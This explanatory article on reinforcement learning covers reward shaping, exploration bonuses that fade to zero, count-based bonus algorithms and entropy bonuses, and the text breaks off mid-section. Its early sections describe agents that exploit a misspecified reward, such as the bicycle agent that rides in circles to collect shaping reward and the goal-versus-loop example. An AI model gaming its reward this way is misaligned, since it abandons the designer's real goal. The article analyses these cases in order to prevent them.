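# Exploration bonuses and learned rewards that fade to zero during reinforcement learning

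## How an added reward changes the best policy, and what fading it promises

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The designer writes a reward that measures what they want, such as a point for winning a game or reaching a destination. This task reward, which many papers call the extrinsic reward, is the standard by which the designer finally judges the agent. Task rewards are often rare. An agent that acts at random may run for a very long time without earning one, and until it does it has little to learn from. Designers therefore often add an intrinsic reward during training, which the agent or its designer computes and which arrives much more often. An exploration bonus is an intrinsic reward for visiting states or trying actions that are new to the agent or that it predicts poorly.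 Other intrinsic rewards are given for apparent progress or for following advice.

An added reward can change which behaviour is best. The usual remedy is to multiply it by a bonus weight β that falls to zero over training, in the expectation that the original best behaviour becomes best again. How well this works depends on how fast β falls relative to the length of training, and on whether the agent gives up what it learned while the bonus lasted.

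### States, policies and values

Researchers usually model reinforcement learning problems as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor. At every step the agent observes the state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to the next state.

The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the first reward plus γ times the second, plus γ² times the third, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps later counts for about 0.35, and a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

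A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. Its value in a state is the expected return from starting there and following the policy. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. Several policies may be optimal, and they all have the same value in each state.

An agent that does not know the rewards in advance has to learn them by trying actions. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, 2022) illustrates the difficulty with a gambler facing several slot machines whose odds he does not know. If he tries them all equally, he wastes many coins on bad machines, but if he settles early on the one that has paid best so far, he may miss a better one. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state, converges to the right values only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state forever. Real agents stop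 far short of that and often settle on a mediocre policy. An exploration bonus is an added reward that encourages them to keep exploring.

### A bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a distant goal. An agent that can barely stay upright will hardly ever reach the goal by accident, so they added a reward for riding towards it, a practice called reward shaping. They did not penalise riding away from the goal. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage from their paper quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. On each lap it collected reward for the stretch towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

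The learning method had worked correctly, because circling was a better policy than riding to the goal under the reward that the agent received. Klassen's slides illustrate this with a row of states that leads to a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If every step toward the goal earns an extra 3, a step forward gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so an agent gains 1 each time it steps forward and then back. The example has no discounting, so an agent that repeats this for long enough can collect more than a goal reward of any size.

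Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards avoid this problem. In their construction, potential-based shaping, the designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state, and the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Along a path s₀, s₁, …, sₙ the discounted sum of these payments is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + γⁿ⁻¹(γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)) = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀),

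because every potential between the first and the last cancels. If the path goes on for ever and the potentials are bounded, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to nothing. If the path ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. Either way every policy collects the same total, −Φ(s₀), so the extra reward cannot move one policy ahead of another. This holds at every bonus weight, since β times a potential is just another potential. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other kind of extra reward for transitions may make a bad policy optimal, unless the designer knows something more about the problem. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant is harmless too.)

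In Klassen's row of states, the fix is to subtract 3 for each step back as well as add 3 for each step forward. Shuffling back and forth then loses 2 per pair of steps, as it did under the original reward.

Exploration bonuses do not normally have this form. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of rewards that change during training, notes that researchers have commonly used them even though they are known to be able to change the optimal policy. Fading is the safeguard for rewards that could do this at full weight.

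### Two ways to fade

A designer can make the bonus weight follow a decay schedule. The combined reward at training step t is then the task reward plus βₜ times the bonus, where βₜ may fall linearly to zero, halve at regular intervals, or drop in stages. Alternatively, the designer can keep the weight fixed and use a self-vanishing bonus, which shrinks as the agent gains experience. One example is a bonus that gets smaller each time the agent returns to a state. A bonus equal to the agent's error in predicting what it will see usually shrinks too, because the error falls as the agent learns. Bahrpeyma calls the scheduled method schedule-driven and the self-vanishing one experience-driven.

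Scheduled and self-vanishing bonuses differ in states that the agent reaches late. A schedule lowers the bonus at the same rate everywhere, including in states the agent has never seen. If the agent first enters a remote room when the weight has dropped from 1 to 0.05, it receives a twentieth of the bonus it would have received at the start. With a self-vanishing bonus, it would still receive the full amount.

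However, a self-vanishing bonus may fail to vanish. Yuan describes the noisy television problem, in which a screen showing random static stays unpredictable however long the agent watches. The agent keeps receiving a bonus for prediction errors, so it may stay in front of the screen and stop exploring. Yuan also considers it a defect when the bonus does vanish, since the agent loses its incentive to explore while there may still be something to find. That complaint is fair, but a designer who wants to recover the task's own best policy needs the bonus to vanish.

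### How much a small bonus can cost

How small must the bonus be before it stops mattering? A short calculation gives an answer. Suppose that the bonus for a single step always lies between 0 and some maximum B, and freeze the weight at β. Let π be the best policy for the task reward and σ the best policy for the combined reward. From some starting state, let V be the discounted task reward that a policy can expect and I the discounted bonus. Every policy's I lies between 0 and B + γB + γ²B + …, which is B/(1 − γ). Since σ is the best policy for the combined reward,

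V(σ) + βI(σ) ≥ V(π) + βI(π).

Moving the terms around gives the loss in task value:

V(π) − V(σ) ≤ β(I(σ) − I(π)) ≤ βB/(1 − γ).

If the bonus is at most B per step and has weight β, the best policy for the combined reward loses at most βB/(1 − γ) of task value, where γ is the discount factor. This loss goes to zero as β does, but the bound is weak when γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.99 and B = 1, the worst case is 100β, so even a weight of 0.01 could mean losing a goal worth 1.

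In a problem with finitely many states and actions, the best policy for the combined reward becomes the best policy for the task once the bonus has faded far enough, before its weight β reaches zero. This property is called preservation in the limit. It holds because there are finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest nonzero amount, Δ, by which any of them falls short of the best possible task value in any state. The best policy for the combined reward falls short by at most βB/(1 − γ). When β is below Δ(1 − γ)/B, this bound is less than Δ, so the policy cannot fall short at all. The bonus then only breaks ties between policies that are equally good at the task.

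The threshold has some practical limits:

- The designer rarely knows Δ, because computing it means more or less solving the problem.
- When states or actions vary continuously, shortfalls can be as small as one likes. There may then be no positive weight at which the loss is exactly zero, although the bound still applies.
- The argument needs a bonus that is a fixed function of state and action. For a self-vanishing bonus one can freeze it at a given moment and take B to be the largest bonus left anywhere, but then a single unvisited corner keeps B at its starting level.

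### The goal and the loop

In a problem with one state, two actions and γ = 0.9, the agent can either go to the goal or go round a loop. Going to the goal earns a task reward of 1 and ends the episode. Going round the loop returns the agent to the same state and earns no task reward, but it collects a bonus of 0.2 multiplied by the weight β. Circling forever is worth 0.2β/(1 − 0.9) = 2β and the goal is worth 1, so the loop is better when β is above 0.5 and the goal is better when β is below it. Circling a few times and then leaving is worth a weighted average of 2β and 1, so it never beats the better of the two pure choices.

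The general formula gives the same threshold. The only possible shortfall is 1, the largest bonus is 0.2, and 1 × 0.1/0.2 = 0.5.

If the weight β falls linearly from 1 to 0 over the training run, the combined reward favours the loop for the first half, and an agent that follows it earns no task reward during that time. This loss adds to the regret, which is the total reward lost during learning compared with acting optimally from the start. If the money runs out after 40% of the planned steps, β is still 0.6 and the best policy for the combined reward is still to circle, which earns no task reward. This is an extreme case of finite-budget bias, the task reward lost because the bonus or its effects have not fully disappeared when training stops.

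The loop can remain the better choice for much more than half the run. If the goal is ten steps away instead of one, discounting cuts its value to 0.9⁹, about 0.39, and the threshold for β drops to about 0.19, so with a linear fade the loop is the better choice for 81% of the run. If the goal is one step away but γ is 0.99, the loop is worth 20β and is the better choice until β reaches 0.05, 95% of the way through the run. With the goal ten steps away and γ back at 0.9, a weight that halves every tenth of the run passes the threshold a little before the quarter mark. But by then this faster fade has also removed most of the exploration bonus, which an agent might need to find a distant goal.

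In the same loop, a bonus that comes from a potential can leave the goal as the best choice. Suppose β stays at 1, the loop state has a potential of −2, and the end of the episode has a potential of 0. Each lap then earns 0.9 × (−2) + 2 = 0.2, the same as the old bonus, but the step to the goal now earns an extra 2. Circling is worth 2 and the goal is worth 3, so the goal leads by 1, as it does under the task reward alone. Bahrpeyma warns against the common statement that a cycle earns no shaping reward under a potential, and this loop is a counterexample. Every lap earns shaping reward, but leaving earns the same total. If the final potential were −2 instead of 0, the step to the goal would earn only an extra 0.2, and circling would be worth more than the goal, 2 compared with 1.2.

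### Preserving the best policy and finding it

Preservation in the limit means that once the added reward's weight is low enough, the best policy under the combined reward is also the best one for the task. It does not guarantee that an agent trained while the reward was changing will end up with that policy. People often conflate these two claims, but the loop shows that the first can hold without the second.

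Fading the bonus makes the goal the best choice again, but a learner may never find it. Suppose a learner starts with an estimate of zero for both actions, happens to take the loop first, and from then on always takes the action with the higher estimate. Its estimate for the loop rises above zero after one lap, while its estimate for the goal stays at zero because it never goes there. The goal becomes the better choice halfway through the linear fade, but the learner keeps circling. By the end of the fade, the bonus is gone and the estimate for the loop has shrunk towards zero without going below it, so the learner still has no reason to try the goal.

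A vanishing bonus is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because the learner must also keep sampling every action. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) studies methods that learn the value of the policy they are following, including Sarsa, the bicycle agent's method. Its condition on exploration, called "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration" (GLIE), has two parts: the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and in the limit it chooses the action with the highest estimate. If an agent picks a random action with probability 1/n on its nth visit to a state, the random trials become rarer but never run out, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. If the probability instead starts at one half and halves with every visit, the agent makes an average of only one random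 trial in that state over its whole life.

The bonus has to disappear for the task's best policy to become optimal again, but an agent that explores only because of its bonus will then take only the actions it currently estimates to be best. It also needs a source of variety that outlasts the bonus, such as a small chance of a random action.

The learner must also still be able to revise its estimates. Suppose it visits the goal now and then and knows that the goal is worth 1, but estimates the loop's reward as the plain average of every reward it has received there. It multiplies this average by 10 to get the loop's value. If it collects loop rewards at a steady rate under the linear fade, the average weight on those rewards starts at 1 and falls to 0.5 only at the end of the run. The learner therefore rates the loop above the goal until the last step, although the loop stopped being the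 better choice at the halfway mark. With unlimited time after the fade, plain averaging would get the answer right. Other update rules forget old rewards faster, and the time they take to unlearn the loop depends on the rule. Persistence is the general term for behaviour learned under a bonus that continues after the bonus has gone.

### What the theorems leave open about finite training

A real training run is finite, and it usually involves a neural network instead of a table of estimates. Bahrpeyma's review sorts methods by the strength of their guarantee. The strongest class preserves the optimal policy exactly, as a fixed potential does. The next recovers it only in the limit, as the extra reward fades to zero, and a bonus on a decay schedule belongs there at best. The remaining classes, in descending order, are methods with weaker formal results, methods that adjust the extra reward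 according to task performance but have no proof, and methods supported only by experiments. Bahrpeyma puts the novelty and prediction-error bonuses that are popular with neural networks in the last class.

Even an exact guarantee only covers which policies are best. Under the right conditions, potentials can change during training and still preserve the optimum, but Bahrpeyma points out that such a change may speed up or slow down learning, and that the theorem determines neither the direction nor the size of the effect. Neural networks add a difficulty because they fit their value estimates to targets that include the extra reward, and those targets move when the reward changes. Many agents also train on a replay buffer, a store of past experience. If the buffer holds only the combined reward, an agent late in training still learns from bonuses at the old, higher weight. Storing the task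 reward and the bonus separately avoids this.

The results on learning speed each apply to particular cases. Bahrpeyma cites Laud and DeJong (2003), who explained the benefit of shaping as a shorter wait between an action and an informative reward, and Gupta and colleagues (2022), who proved that certain choices of shaped reward reduce the amount of experience an agent needs. Wiewiora (2003) showed that, for a learner that keeps a table, a fixed potential has the same effect on learning as using the potentials as the table's initial estimates, which experience later corrects. This equivalence requires that the agent choose actions by comparing estimates, so that adding the same amount to all of them changes nothing. With neural networks, however, Müller and Kudenko (2025) found that adding a constant to the potential, which should make no difference in theory, measurably changed how well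 shaping worked.

According to Bahrpeyma, it is unresolved how the speed at which the extra reward changes relates to the learner's stability. Bahrpeyma found papers by following citations, without a systematic search, so the review may have missed something. The closest theorem it summarises, by Lidayan and colleagues (2025), covers extra rewards that are differences of a potential over the agent's whole history, where the potential is bounded and only rises. For any margin of error, there is a training step after which the agent's best policy under the shaped reward comes within that margin of the best task return. As Bahrpeyma states the theorem, it gives no way to work out which step that is, so the theory is still far from providing a usable schedule.

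## Bonuses that shrink as visits are counted

Researchers understand fading best in problems small enough for the agent to keep a table of how often it has tried each action in each state. The agent can then give itself a bonus that shrinks as the count rises, so nobody has to choose a decay schedule. Theorists have also worked out how fast such a bonus may fall and how much reward the agent can lose before the bonus has faded.

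### Why the square root of the count

Suppose an agent has pulled the arm of a slot machine n times, and each pull pays between 0 and 1. The difference between the average payment and the arm's true mean tends to shrink in proportion to 1/√n. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.05, this margin is about 0.14 after 100 pulls, 0.07 after 400 and 0.014 after 10,000, so four times as many pulls halve the margin.

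Interval Estimation adds the margin to each arm's average and pulls the arm with the highest total. Suppose every true mean lies within its margin. Then the best arm's total is at least its true mean, and the chosen arm's total is at least as high. The chosen arm's true mean is at most two margins below its own total, so it is below the best arm's true mean by at most twice the chosen arm's margin. If that margin is small, the arm is nearly the best one, and if it is large, the pull gives the agent a useful measurement. The agent is optimistic only about arms it knows little about, a principle called optimism in the face of uncertainty.

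### MBIE-EB and the PAC-MDP guarantee

Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, extended this idea to problems with many states. Their algorithm MBIE-EB (model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus) keeps the average reward R̂(s, a) for each action a in each state s, and the observed frequency T̂(s′ | s, a) of each next state s′. It then solves

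Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) + β/√n(s, a),

where the sum runs over next states and n(s, a) is the number of times the agent has tried a in s. The agent always takes the action with the highest Q. Because the bonus enters the values of all the states that lead to a little-tried action, the agent will plan a route of many steps to reach it. It also recomputes Q from the current counts, so a large bonus that it collected long ago leaves no trace in its estimates. A learner that keeps a plain average of past combined rewards does not have this advantage.

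Strehl and Littman's guarantee limits the number of bad steps the agent takes. A step is bad if the value of the agent's current policy, measured from its current state, is more than ε below that of the best policy. An algorithm is PAC-MDP (probably approximately correct in Markov decision processes) if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of bad steps in an unlimited run stays below some polynomial in the number of states S, the number of actions A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). The computing time per step must also stay below such a polynomial. Bad steps can occur at any time, because an agent may take arbitrarily long to reach some part of a problem and will make mistakes once it gets there.

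MBIE-EB meets this definition when β = √(ln(2SAm/δ)/2)/(1 − γ), where m is a number of tries that the designer fixes in advance. With this β, the agent's estimates are very unlikely to fall below the true best values. If the agent's plan stays among actions that it has tried at least m times, its model of those actions is accurate, so the plan is nearly as good as the agent estimates. Otherwise, the plan has a real chance of reaching an action with fewer than m tries. Such plans eventually run out, because each one that reaches such an action adds to its count, and each count needs to reach only m.

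Leaving out logarithms and constants, the limit on bad steps is S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶). For 10 states, 2 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this is 200 billion. This worst-case limit does not predict how long a run will take, but it is so high that the theorem is little help to someone with a fixed budget.

The bonus in this proof never reaches zero. After m tries of an action in a state, the agent ignores further data about it and the bonus stays at β/√m. Strehl and Littman choose m large enough that the resulting loss in task value, at most β/√m divided by 1 − γ, is no more than ε/4. They stop the updates mainly for the sake of the proof, and report that a very large or unlimited m performed better in their experiments.

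### How fast the bonus may fall

Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, studied a bonus that shrinks faster than 1/√n. Their algorithm, Bayesian Exploration Bonus (BEB), adds β/(1 + n) to the reward. After 100 tries, a 1/√n bonus has fallen to a tenth of its value after one try, while BEB's has fallen to about a fiftieth.

BEB is judged against a different benchmark, the best policy for a Bayesian agent, which starts with a probability distribution over possible environments and updates it with each observation. This policy maximises expected reward under those beliefs, taking into account what the agent would learn from each action, but it takes too much computation to find except in very simple problems. Kolter and Ng proved that BEB comes within ε of it on all but about SAH⁶/ε² steps, leaving out logarithms, where H is the number of steps the agent plans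 ahead. The bonus can shrink as 1/n because, after n observations, one more can shift the predicted probabilities of the next states by a total of at most 2/(1 + n). The 1/n rate therefore reflects how much the next observation could change the agent's beliefs, whereas 1/√n reflects how far those beliefs may still be from the truth.

That difference matters when the agent is judged against the true best policy. Kolter and Ng proved that an algorithm cannot be PAC-MDP if its bonus stays below β/nᵖ, for a constant β and a power p greater than 1/2. For any such bonus, there is a problem in which, with probability above 0.15, the agent falls short of the best policy by at least a fixed amount on an unlimited number of steps.

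Their counterexample has two arms. One pays 1 with probability 3/4, which the agent does not know, and otherwise nothing. The other pays a fixed, known amount slightly below 3/4. Take β = 1 and p = 1, and let the known arm pay 3/4 − 1/22, about 0.705. In about 16% of runs, the uncertain arm would pay out 14 times or fewer in its first 22 pulls. The agent's estimate is then at most 0.636 and its bonus is 0.045, for a total of at most 0.68. It switches to the known arm, if it has not already done so, and never returns, because its estimate and bonus for the uncertain arm no longer change. It loses an average of 0.045 on every remaining step.

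With a bonus of 1/√n, the agent would have added 0.21 to the same estimate and kept pulling. The error from this kind of bad luck shrinks as 1/√n, so a bonus that shrinks at the same rate can offset it if β is large enough, while a bonus that shrinks faster eventually becomes smaller than the error. To make β large enough, MBIE-EB includes the failure probability δ in its formula for β.

A 1/n bonus can still do well in a run of limited length. Kolter and Ng tested both algorithms on a chain of five states with two actions, where each action had the opposite of its intended effect 20% of the time. With the best β they found for each algorithm, BEB earned more reward than MBIE-EB over 5,000 steps, averaged over 500 trials. The best β for BEB was 2.5, while their theorem requires 2H², which is 72 here. They stress that the problem is extremely small, and that their counterexample is an extreme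 case with a slight loss per step.

Szita and Lőrincz (2008), in *The many faces of optimism*, obtained a similar result with an algorithm called OIM (optimistic initial model), whose optimism amounts to a bonus that falls as 1/n. They tested it on RiverSwim, a problem with six positions in a river. Staying at the lower end gives a reward of 5 per step and the upper end gives 10,000, but each attempt to swim upstream succeeds 30% of the time. Over 5,000 steps, OIM collected a total reward of 3.20 million, against 3.09 million for MBIE-EB. In a second problem, SixArms, OIM collected 10.0 million and MBIE-EB 9.5 million, with overlapping margins of error. The MBIE-EB scores came from an earlier paper, which had tuned MBIE-EB's parameters.

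Szita and Lőrincz also proved that OIM is near-optimal on all but a polynomial number of steps. This is compatible with Kolter and Ng's theorem because OIM's bonus starts higher when the designer asks for more precision. For a large enough β, β/n stays above the typical error until that error is too small to matter at the chosen precision. Kolter and Ng instead fix β first and then find a precision that the agent fails to reach.

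OIM also stores the value of task rewards separately from the value of exploration and adds the two only when choosing an action. Szita and Lőrincz point out that a designer can therefore switch exploration off immediately at any time by setting its weight to zero. With a single combined estimate, the agent would first have to unlearn the bonus.

### What a regret bound means for a fixed budget

Regret is the total reward an agent loses through bad steps, whereas PAC-MDP only counts those steps. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) bounds the regret of an algorithm called UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration). The agent plays K episodes of H steps, for a total of T = KH steps, and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Before each episode, the agent plans backwards from the last step using its estimated transition frequencies.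 It adds a bonus to the value of every action and caps every value at H, because the total reward in an episode cannot exceed H.

The simpler bonus is 7HL/√n, where L = ln(5SAT/δ). The factor H allows for the worst case, in which the next state could be worth anything from 0 to H. A refined bonus replaces H with the observed spread in the values of the next states, plus corrections. If an action leads to several states that are about equally good, the agent needs few tries to value it. With the refined bonus, regret is with high probability at most

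30HL√(SAK) + 2500H²S²AL² + 4H^(3/2)√(KL).

The first term grows with the square root of the run length, so a run four times as long halves that term's contribution to the average loss per step. When T is at least H³S³A and SA is at least H, the whole bound is √(HSAT) up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on that in the worst case by more than a logarithmic factor.

Before that point the middle term dominates. It grows with T only through L, so it is a nearly fixed amount of regret from learning the environment. With 5 states, 2 actions and episodes of 10 steps, H³S³A is 250,000 steps, but the constants make the real threshold far higher. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI*, reduced the constants and noted that the original bound lacked a factor of e. An agent can lose at most 1 per step, so a regret bound is informative only when it is below T.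 With their constants and δ = 0.05, the bound falls below T in this small problem only after about 11 billion steps.

In the same problem, with a run of a million steps, L is about 20.7 and the simple bonus exceeds H until n reaches about 21,000. Until then, the agent's estimate for that action stays at the cap, whatever the agent has observed. Trying ten state-action pairs that many times takes about a fifth of the run. Drago and colleagues showed that a bonus of 2HL/√n, with a slightly larger L, is enough, which reduces the number of tries to about 2,100.

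Their experiments support this. In random problems with 3 states and 3 actions, UCBVI's regret with the original simple bonus began to level off only in runs of a million episodes, while the refined bonus did far better. In a five-state RiverSwim, tightening the refined bonus by a factor of about 1.4 cut regret by a factor of 1.87. They also tested MVP, an algorithm by Zhang and colleagues (2024) that achieves the best possible rate for runs of any length. But its constants are much larger, and its regret in RiverSwim was still growing linearly when the test ended.

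The bonus also depends on the planned run length T, which appears in L. The designer therefore has to fix T in advance, and a longer run gets a slightly larger bonus at every visit count.

### Removing a bonus all at once

In a two-armed bandit, the reward an agent loses depends on when its exploration bonus fades. Suppose the run lasts T = 10,000 steps, one arm's average reward is g = 0.1 higher than the other's, and each reward has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The designer adds a bonus large enough to make the agent try both arms equally often until each has had m trials, then removes it. From then on, the agent always pulls the arm with the higher average reward so far.

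The trials of the worse arm cost mg. The difference between the two averages has mean g and variance 2/m, so the chance that it points the wrong way is at most exp(−mg²/4). If it does, the agent loses g on each of the remaining T − 2m steps. Expected regret is therefore at most

mg + (T − 2m)g·exp(−mg²/4).

| Trials per arm (m) | Cost of the trials | Bound on total regret | Exact expected regret | Chance of ending on the worse arm |
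|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 602 | 172 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 166 | 110 | 1.3% |
| 4,000 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 0.0004% |

Removing the bonus after 200 trials per arm shortens exploration but leaves a 16% chance that the agent pulls the worse arm for the rest of the run. With 4,000 trials per arm, the agent almost certainly picks the right arm, but it uses 8,000 of its 10,000 steps exploring. The exact column replaces the exponential bound with the true probability of a wrong choice, assuming normally distributed noise. The regret bound is lowest at about 1,200 trials per arm, but the exact regret is lowest at about 650, so a designer who relies on the bound will explore for too long.

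The best m also depends on g, which the designer does not know. A count bonus of c/√n does not require knowing g. The agent mostly stops returning to the worse arm once c/√n has fallen to about g, which takes roughly c²/g² pulls. If the gap g is half as large, the agent needs four times as many pulls to tell the arms apart.

### Putting a designer's guess into the bonus

UCBVI initially treats every state as if it could have the maximum value, so it has to visit even poor states many times to rule them out. Gupta and colleagues reduce these wasted visits in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (2022). Their algorithm, UCBVI-Shaped, scales the bonus by a designer's rough guess of each state's value, so the agent spends less effort on states that the designer considers poor. It also caps the agent's estimate of each state's value at a fixed multiple of the guess.

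Suppose the agent can already earn 5, the designer guesses that a side corridor is worth 0.1, and the multiple is 3. The agent's estimate for the corridor can never exceed 0.3, so it has no reason to go in. The survey *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) summarises the result as a regret bound that depends less on the size of the state space, with no loss of long-run performance. In maze experiments, the gain was largest where agents tended to waste time in irrelevant areas.

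The claim holds only when the problem is small enough for a table, the agent knows the task reward, and the true best value of each state lies between the guess and the chosen multiple of it. The upper limit matters most. If the corridor leads to a goal worth 10, the cap of 0.3 still applies and the agent never finds out. The guess's effect on the size of the bonus fades as counts rise, but the cap does not fade, so a guess that is too low can do lasting harm.

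### Where self-vanishing bonuses fail

#### Large state spaces

The run length needed for UCBVI's bound to reach the best possible rate grows with the cube of the number of states, so doubling the number of states makes that run eight times as long. An agent that sees through a camera may never see the same image twice, in which case all its counts stay at 0 or 1 and the bonus never shrinks. Bellemare and colleagues (2016) replaced the count with a pseudo-count, which they infer from how much a predictor's probability for an observation rises after the agent sees it again. How fast the bonus shrinks then depends on which images the predictor treats as similar.

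#### Random noise

A bonus for prediction errors does not require counting visits, but random outcomes can keep it from vanishing, as with the noisy television. The average squared error of a prediction is the sum of the error of the agent's model, which shrinks with experience, and the variance of the outcome, which does not. For a fair coin that shows 0 or 1, the best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 on every toss. At a bonus weight of 1 and γ = 0.99, watching the coin forever is worth 25, so the agent would prefer it to any goal worth less. Random network distillation, a bonus that became known through Atari games, avoids noise in the outcome by predicting a fixed function of what the agent sees.

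Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to a confusion between two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that more data can't remove. They argue that a bonus should track only epistemic uncertainty, and use information gain, the amount by which a new observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about how the environment works. The first toss of a coin that the agent knows to be fair gives no information gain. They prove that bonuses of this type converge to zero once the agent is certain enough about the environment. With neural networks, an agent can only approximate its uncertainty, for example by training several networks and measuring how much they disagree.

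For a coin of unknown bias, the expected information gain from one more toss after n tosses is roughly 1/(2n). A bonus proportional to this gain, with a fixed weight, falls faster than 1/√n, so Kolter and Ng's counterexample applies to it. A bonus proportional to the square root of the gain would fall as 1/√n, like MBIE-EB's. Caron and colleagues prove that information gain converges to zero, which solves the noise problem but does not settle whether the bonus lasts long enough.

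Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) show in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* that count-based bonuses can also favour uninformative observations over informative ones. Their agent chooses once between two modes of a machine. Inspection reveals whether an alarm will ever ring and then leaves the display off. Play keeps the display showing random digits and colours whose probabilities the agent already knows. The agent receives 1/√(N + 1) for each observation, where N is how often it has seen that observation before. Play earns more because its visits are spread over several observations, while a blank display repeats the same one. In every run of 64 steps or more, all the policies that maximise this bonus skip the inspection.

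More time does not correct this choice. As the run grows without limit, the average bonus per step falls to zero for every policy, so inspecting and playing become equally good by that measure. With a reward for surprising observations, playing is the better choice at every discount factor below 1. Viteri and colleagues also find versions of information gain whose best policies learn less than they could. If there are finitely many possible environments and the agent gives each some probability at the start, the undiscounted total of information gain rises with every improvement in exploration. Their results concern the best policies for an intrinsic reward without a task reward, and an agent may gather more evidence while it is still learning such a policy.

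#### Bonuses that fade with skill

Some self-vanishing bonuses depend on how well the agent performs. In *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic*, Bagatella, Krause and Martius (2024) study tasks that a designer writes as logical formulas, such as "visit the first and third fields again and again, and never enter the second". A small automaton, a diagram of stages joined by arrows, tracks progress through the formula, and certain stages count as success. Their method estimates how often the agent moves from each stage to each other stage, computes a value for every stage from these estimates, and uses the values as a potential. It initially assumes that the agent can move to any neighbouring stage in one step, and corrects this assumption as evidence comes in.

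A simplified case shows when such a reward disappears. Suppose the agent reaches the second stage from the first with probability q and otherwise falls into a trap for good. From the second stage it always succeeds and then starts again. Each success earns 1, and the method applies the discount factor γ only at successes. Once the estimates match the agent's behaviour, the reward for moving from the first stage to the second is (1 − q)/(1 − γq). With γ = 0.9, this is 0.91 for an agent that avoids the trap 50% of the time, 0.53 at 90% and 0.09 at 99%. It reaches zero only when the agent never fails. An agent that still falls into the trap half the time after a million attempts receives 0.91, because the reward does not depend on the number of visits.

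This matters less than it would for a bonus on prediction errors, because a potential-based reward need not vanish to leave the best policy unchanged. However, Bagatella and colleagues prove that a policy that is best with the added reward is also best for the task if the policy's accumulated discount shrinks to zero. Under their discounting, this requires the agent to keep reaching the success stages forever.

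## Entropy bonuses with a decaying weight

An entropy bonus rewards an agent for choosing at random, whatever it has tried before. Unlike a count bonus, which rewards the agent for trying what it has rarely tried, it does not shrink as experience accumulates, so some rule must lower its weight. Theorists have worked out the drawbacks of different rules more exactly for this bonus than for any other.

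### What the bonus pays for

Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is. If a policy π picks action a in state s with probability π(a | s), its entropy in that state is

H = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s),

where the sum runs over the actions. An agent that always takes the same action has an entropy of 0. With A actions, entropy reaches its maximum, log A, when all of them are equally likely. That is 0.69 for two actions and 1.39 for four. At every step the agent receives the task reward plus τ times the entropy. The number τ is the bonus weight, which researchers in this area usually call the temperature.

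Some papers instead subtract τ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and a fixed reference policy, which measures how far the policy is from the reference. If the reference picks all A actions equally often, the divergence equals log A minus the entropy, so in a problem that never ends, the KL penalty and the entropy bonus give the same best policy. Language model training uses a KL penalty like this.

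With an entropy bonus of weight τ, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), where Q(s, a) is the value of taking a in s, including future bonuses. A slightly worse action therefore gets a slightly lower probability. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that this policy is unique and describes it as "bounded rationality". As τ falls, the best action's probability approaches 1, but every other action keeps some probability as long as τ is positive. An entropy bonus therefore slightly reduces task reward until its weight reaches zero, whereas a bonus that depends only on state and action stops affecting the best policy at some positive weight.

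### Bias and optimisation error

Write V(π) for the task value of a policy and V_τ(π) for its value with the entropy bonus, and mark the best achievable values with a star. Entropy is never negative, so V* is at most V_τ*. Therefore

V* − V(π) ≤ [V_τ* − V_τ(π)] + [V_τ(π) − V(π)].

The first bracket is the optimisation error, or how far the policy still falls short of the best policy for the combined reward. The second is the entropy bonus that the policy collects, which is at most τ log A/(1 − γ). The same limit applies to the bias, the task value that the best policy for the combined reward loses. With four actions, γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.01, the limit is 1.39. A smaller τ reduces the bias but makes the optimisation error fall more slowly.

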